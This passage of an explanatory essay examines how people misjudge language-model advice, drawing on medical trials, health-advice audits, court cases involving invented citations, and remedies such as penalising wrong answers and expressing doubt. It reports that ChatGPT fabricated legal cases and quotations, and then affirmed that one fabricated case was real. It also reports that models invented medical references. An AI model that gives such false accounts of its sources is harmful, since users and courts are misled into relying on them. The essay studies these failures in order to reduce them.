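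The survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests one way aversion could arise. Their model predicted that people would change their beliefs 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer, but only 32 percent after a right one. People don't become more confident that a language model can do advanced chemistry when it correctly answers an easy question about colours, but they are more likely to revise their opinion of its chemistry if it gets that question wrong.

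It is sensible to doubt a person's expertise when they fail at something easy, because a chemist who doesn't know basic colours is probably not a good chemist. Such failures are a worse guide to language models, which can fail at easy tasks for reasons that have little to do with the hard ones. Someone who saw DeepSeek-V3 miscount the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" might reject its correct warning about taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

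Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues did worse by rejecting the model's advice. On the multiple-choice questions, they usually gave the same answer as the model. When they changed it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. In the untimed half of Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people did not follow about a fifth of the correct answers they had asked for. This mistake is easy to miss outside an experiment, because people often never learn that the advice they ignored was good.

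People can also dismiss a system on principle, before seeing it make any mistakes. Lin argues that slogans such as "just autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots" mislead as much as talk of artificial minds does, because people treat one true feature of the models as a full account of what they can do. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a broader argument about the data, scale and harms of language models.

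Lin finds the same habit in the rules of academic publishers. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science tell authors that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats such thinking as something a system has either fully or not at all. An editor who took the sentence literally might ignore a model's correct report of a mistake in a manuscript, even though checking it would take only a few minutes.

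## Harm in medicine and law, and what reduces it

An editor who ignores a language model when it correctly points out a mistake in a manuscript usually loses little. People risk more when they ask a chatbot about their symptoms or put its answers in a court filing. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites OpenAI's report that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice.

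Harm can arise because the system is wrong, because the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one, or because the user and the system misinterpret each other, for example when a patient leaves out an important symptom. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others.

### A trial with members of the public

The best evidence on patients comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves as the patient in one or two of ten medical cases, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each case, and four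 others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models.

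| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of responses. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half. Participants with a chatbot chose the right action less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group. Even so, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes.

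### Where the exchange failed

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time alone and 69 percent in conversation with participants. So something went wrong before the participants had any advice to judge. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

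Two people told GPT-4o about the student's headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, which was the right advice because the case was a bleed around the brain. Only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic warning sign of such a bleed, though Bean and colleagues present the exchanges as inconsistent advice on very similar messages. The chatbot failed by not asking the first person how suddenly the headache had started. Doctors who understand headaches ask about missing facts that would change their advice.

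The chatbots also misread some messages by giving too much weight to a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

The larger loss came afterwards, when participants gave their final answers. A relevant condition had come up in 69 percent of conversations. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39 percent were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

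The scoring makes this loss look worse than it was. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, no matter how many wrong ones it also listed. Someone who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have succeeded about twice as often as the participants did, without knowing any more about the medical problem.

Few of these failures clearly involve mistaking competence for understanding. Judging by how they justified their choices, two participants seem to have treated the chatbot like a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another did the opposite, holding back information to test the chatbot's suggestions. Most of the others who went wrong may have had too little medical knowledge to choose between two plausible conditions.

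The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones exist by late 2026. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people get from it. The participants were imagining symptoms they had read about. A person in pain might describe their own symptoms better, or worse if they panicked.

Developers could easily miss this problem because the usual tests don't involve people. Scores on medical exam questions were mostly unrelated to how well participants did when using the same model. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, but it had difficulty with different cases than people did.

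### An audit designed to provoke errors

An audit in *BMJ Open* is often quoted alongside the trial, though the two measured different things. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, and two experts in each field rated the answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that they found 49.6 percent of the 250 answers problematic, with 30 percent somewhat problematic and 19.6 percent highly problematic.

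CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that the researchers picked fields full of misinformation, such as vaccines and stem cells, and designed the questions to push the models towards bad advice. These figures therefore don't measure how often chatbots mislead people who ask ordinary questions. One question was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes that it has some. People do ask such questions, though the audit didn't measure how often, and a system that understood the subject would challenge the assumption.

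The free chatbots in the audit were also far from the best available today. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists them as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2. ChatGPT 3.5 came out in November 2022 and was already old when the audit took place.

In the audit, the system itself gave wrong answers. No patients took part, so the audit can't show whether anyone would have believed those answers or acted on them. The audit of Google's health overviews has the same limitation. In the *Nature Medicine* trial, by contrast, the models could usually identify a relevant condition, but the users still missed it.

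Small tests of newer models give mixed results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, which covers a single wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading content in 8 of 44 answers. None of the 8 came from ChatGPT 5.5, and the researchers judged no answer potentially harmful. References are still a weak point. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18.2 and 50.0 percent of ChatGPT-5.2's references on this skin disease were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 percent of the questions, leaving readers no sources to look up.

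### Six cases that never existed

Invented references have caused the most visible trouble in court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued an airline in New York over an injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing earlier decisions in his favour. *AI Hallucination Cases*, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of rulings on such references, records that at least six of the decisions didn't exist. ChatGPT had made them up, along with quotations from them.

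The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to provide copies. They went back to ChatGPT and submitted the "opinions" it wrote. In a June 2023 ruling, the judge wrote that one of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins with a man's death and then turns into a dispute about another man's missed flight. He called its legal analysis "gibberish". He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

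Anyone who read *Varghese* carefully should have become suspicious, but lawyers often judge a citation without reading the whole decision. They check whether it has the parties' names, a volume and page number, a court and a year, and whether it suits the argument. A language model is trained on a huge number of real citations and easily reproduces their pattern, much as it produces a plausible date for a birthday it hasn't learned. The citation for *Varghese* gave a real volume and page, but a different case appears there.

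In a brief written by a person, exact details are good evidence that someone looked the case up, because few lawyers would risk ending their careers by inventing a volume and page number. An invented page number is no harder for a language model to produce than a real one, so exact details in its output are very weak evidence that the case was looked up.

Other checks failed too. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered yes. This answer came from the same system as the citation, so it was not an independent check. Schwartz also could not find some of the cases elsewhere, but he had limited access to legal databases and assumed the cases were unpublished or hard to get.

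The lawyers could have discovered ChatGPT's error by looking the cases up properly. Schwartz testified that he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of search engine and never thought it could make up a case. He could make that mistake about whether the system retrieves or generates text without believing that it understands law. Asking ChatGPT to vouch for its own citation comes closer to mistaking fluency for understanding, because it assumes that the system remembers where the case came from.

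### How many such cases there are

Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases worldwide on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. The database grew by about five cases a day, although some of the additions may be older rulings. American entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026.

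These are rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. Not all of them are punishments. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction. We can't tell from the count how often AI-assisted filings go wrong, because nobody knows how many there are or how many fakes went unnoticed. Any rise in the count may be due to courts and opponents getting better at spotting fakes.

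### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal databases offer tools that retrieve real cases before a language model writes the answer. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several of these tools in 2024 and published the results in a journal in 2025. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the tools' hallucination rates at 17 to 33 percent. GPT-4 without such a database had a rate of 43 percent in the same test, so retrieval reduced hallucinations but didn't eliminate them.

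Most of these failures were not like *Varghese*. The Stanford researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. One question asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but the tool accepted the premise and added more false information. Some questions included a false premise on purpose, so the rates probably overstate the errors in routine research. The rates are also for products from 2024.

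A real citation attached to a false statement is in one respect harder to catch than an invented case, because a lawyer who looks it up will find that the case exists. Someone has to read the decision to catch the error, and a more reliable brand may make lawyers less likely to do so. In a 2026 case, *Farris*, a lawyer had used such a tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel, and a federal appeals court warned that the risk of errors persists "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

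### Rewarding "I don't know"

Adam Kalai and colleagues, who blame much hallucination on tests that reward guessing, propose changing the marking. A test would state a confidence threshold t in its instructions. A right answer would earn one point and "I don't know" would earn none, while a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right would then expect

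$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60 percent sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it does better to admit that it doesn't know.

Figures that OpenAI published in September 2025 suggest what this could achieve. They compare two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions with short answers.

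| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Under ordinary marking, o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model. With a penalty of three points per mistake, it would score −201 on 100 questions, compared with −56 for the newer model. The newer model gave slightly fewer right answers and about two-thirds fewer wrong ones. However, the models differ in many ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of rewarding "I don't know". People who get no answer half the time may also switch to a chatbot that always gives one.

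This remedy works only when the system is wrong and its internal probabilities reflect that. It might have prevented *Varghese*. It would have done little for the participants in the *Nature Medicine* trial, because the models could name a relevant condition when they were given the whole case. Those participants needed a chatbot that asked about missing symptoms and made clear which of its suggestions fitted best. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such designs with real users before release, but they didn't test one.

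### Expressing doubt

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Accuracy seems to have risen because people followed fewer wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

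Expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, got a similar result by using colour, rather than wording, to highlight figures with lower model confidence. People choosing a car then noticed many more of the model's mistakes, while most other measures of their experience hardly changed.

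### General warnings

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes appears beside every answer, good or bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people, who had a language model's advice while answering logic questions or estimating quantities in pictures. The measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. People were also sometimes more confident after wrongly following or rejecting its advice.

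A general warning can do more harm than good. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and people follow all of its answers. A warning then makes them reject 30 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones. If they know the right answer to 40 percent of the six questions where they reject a wrong answer, they gain 2.4 right answers on average. They also lose the eight right answers they reject, so their score falls from 80 to 74.4. In this example, the warning would help only if people rejected fewer than 3 percent of the right answers.

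The result would be different if the warning made people look things up, but that may be too much to expect of sick people. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for cancer information, cites evidence that anxiety keeps most patients with cancer from verifying what they read. Payment with immediate feedback helped more in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, but patients seldom get immediate feedback on a diagnosis.

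### Answering first

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some decided first and then saw a simulated AI's suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to see it. As a group, people using these three designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who were immediately shown the suggestion with an explanation.

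People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that offers those designs may lose customers. The designs also tended to help people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't, although the second group may need more protection. Doctors did better in the trial where they and GPT-4 first assessed each case separately, which suggests that a version of this approach helps them.

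Committing to a guess first is less useful to someone who knows nothing about the question. It could also backfire if people put their guess in the prompt. Several participants in the *Nature Medicine* trial asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot could reply. A patient with a theory would probably do better to write it down, describe all the symptoms to the chatbot without mentioning the theory, and then compare the chatbot's answer with it.

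### Duties to verify

Lawyers in the United States already have to check what they file, whatever tool they used, and some courts have added explicit rules. UNC Law Library cites a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it.

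The growing number of cases shows that a duty to verify citations doesn't by itself stop invented ones, but it doesn't show whether there would be even more without that duty. In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. The judge questioned him about them and warned him that he still had to verify his cases. His explanation had already included another false citation, and he later filed another brief with one more. He said he had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself.

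Looking up all 60 cases would have taken five hours at five minutes each. Instead, his client lost the lawsuit by default in February 2026, and in October the judge ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the problem.

Software could do much of this work. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that a company called LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and classed 53 percent as invented cases, 20 percent as false quotations, and 26 percent as misdescriptions of real cases. A program could catch most of the invented cases and false quotations without understanding any law, by looking up each citation in a legal database and searching the decision for the quoted words. Misdescriptions are harder to detect because someone has to compare the description with the decision.

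The duty is also hard to meet for many of the people who now file invented cases. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involved people representing themselves. Courts can fine these litigants or dismiss their claims, but the litigants have no law licence to lose. Many also can't afford the databases that would show that a case doesn't exist.
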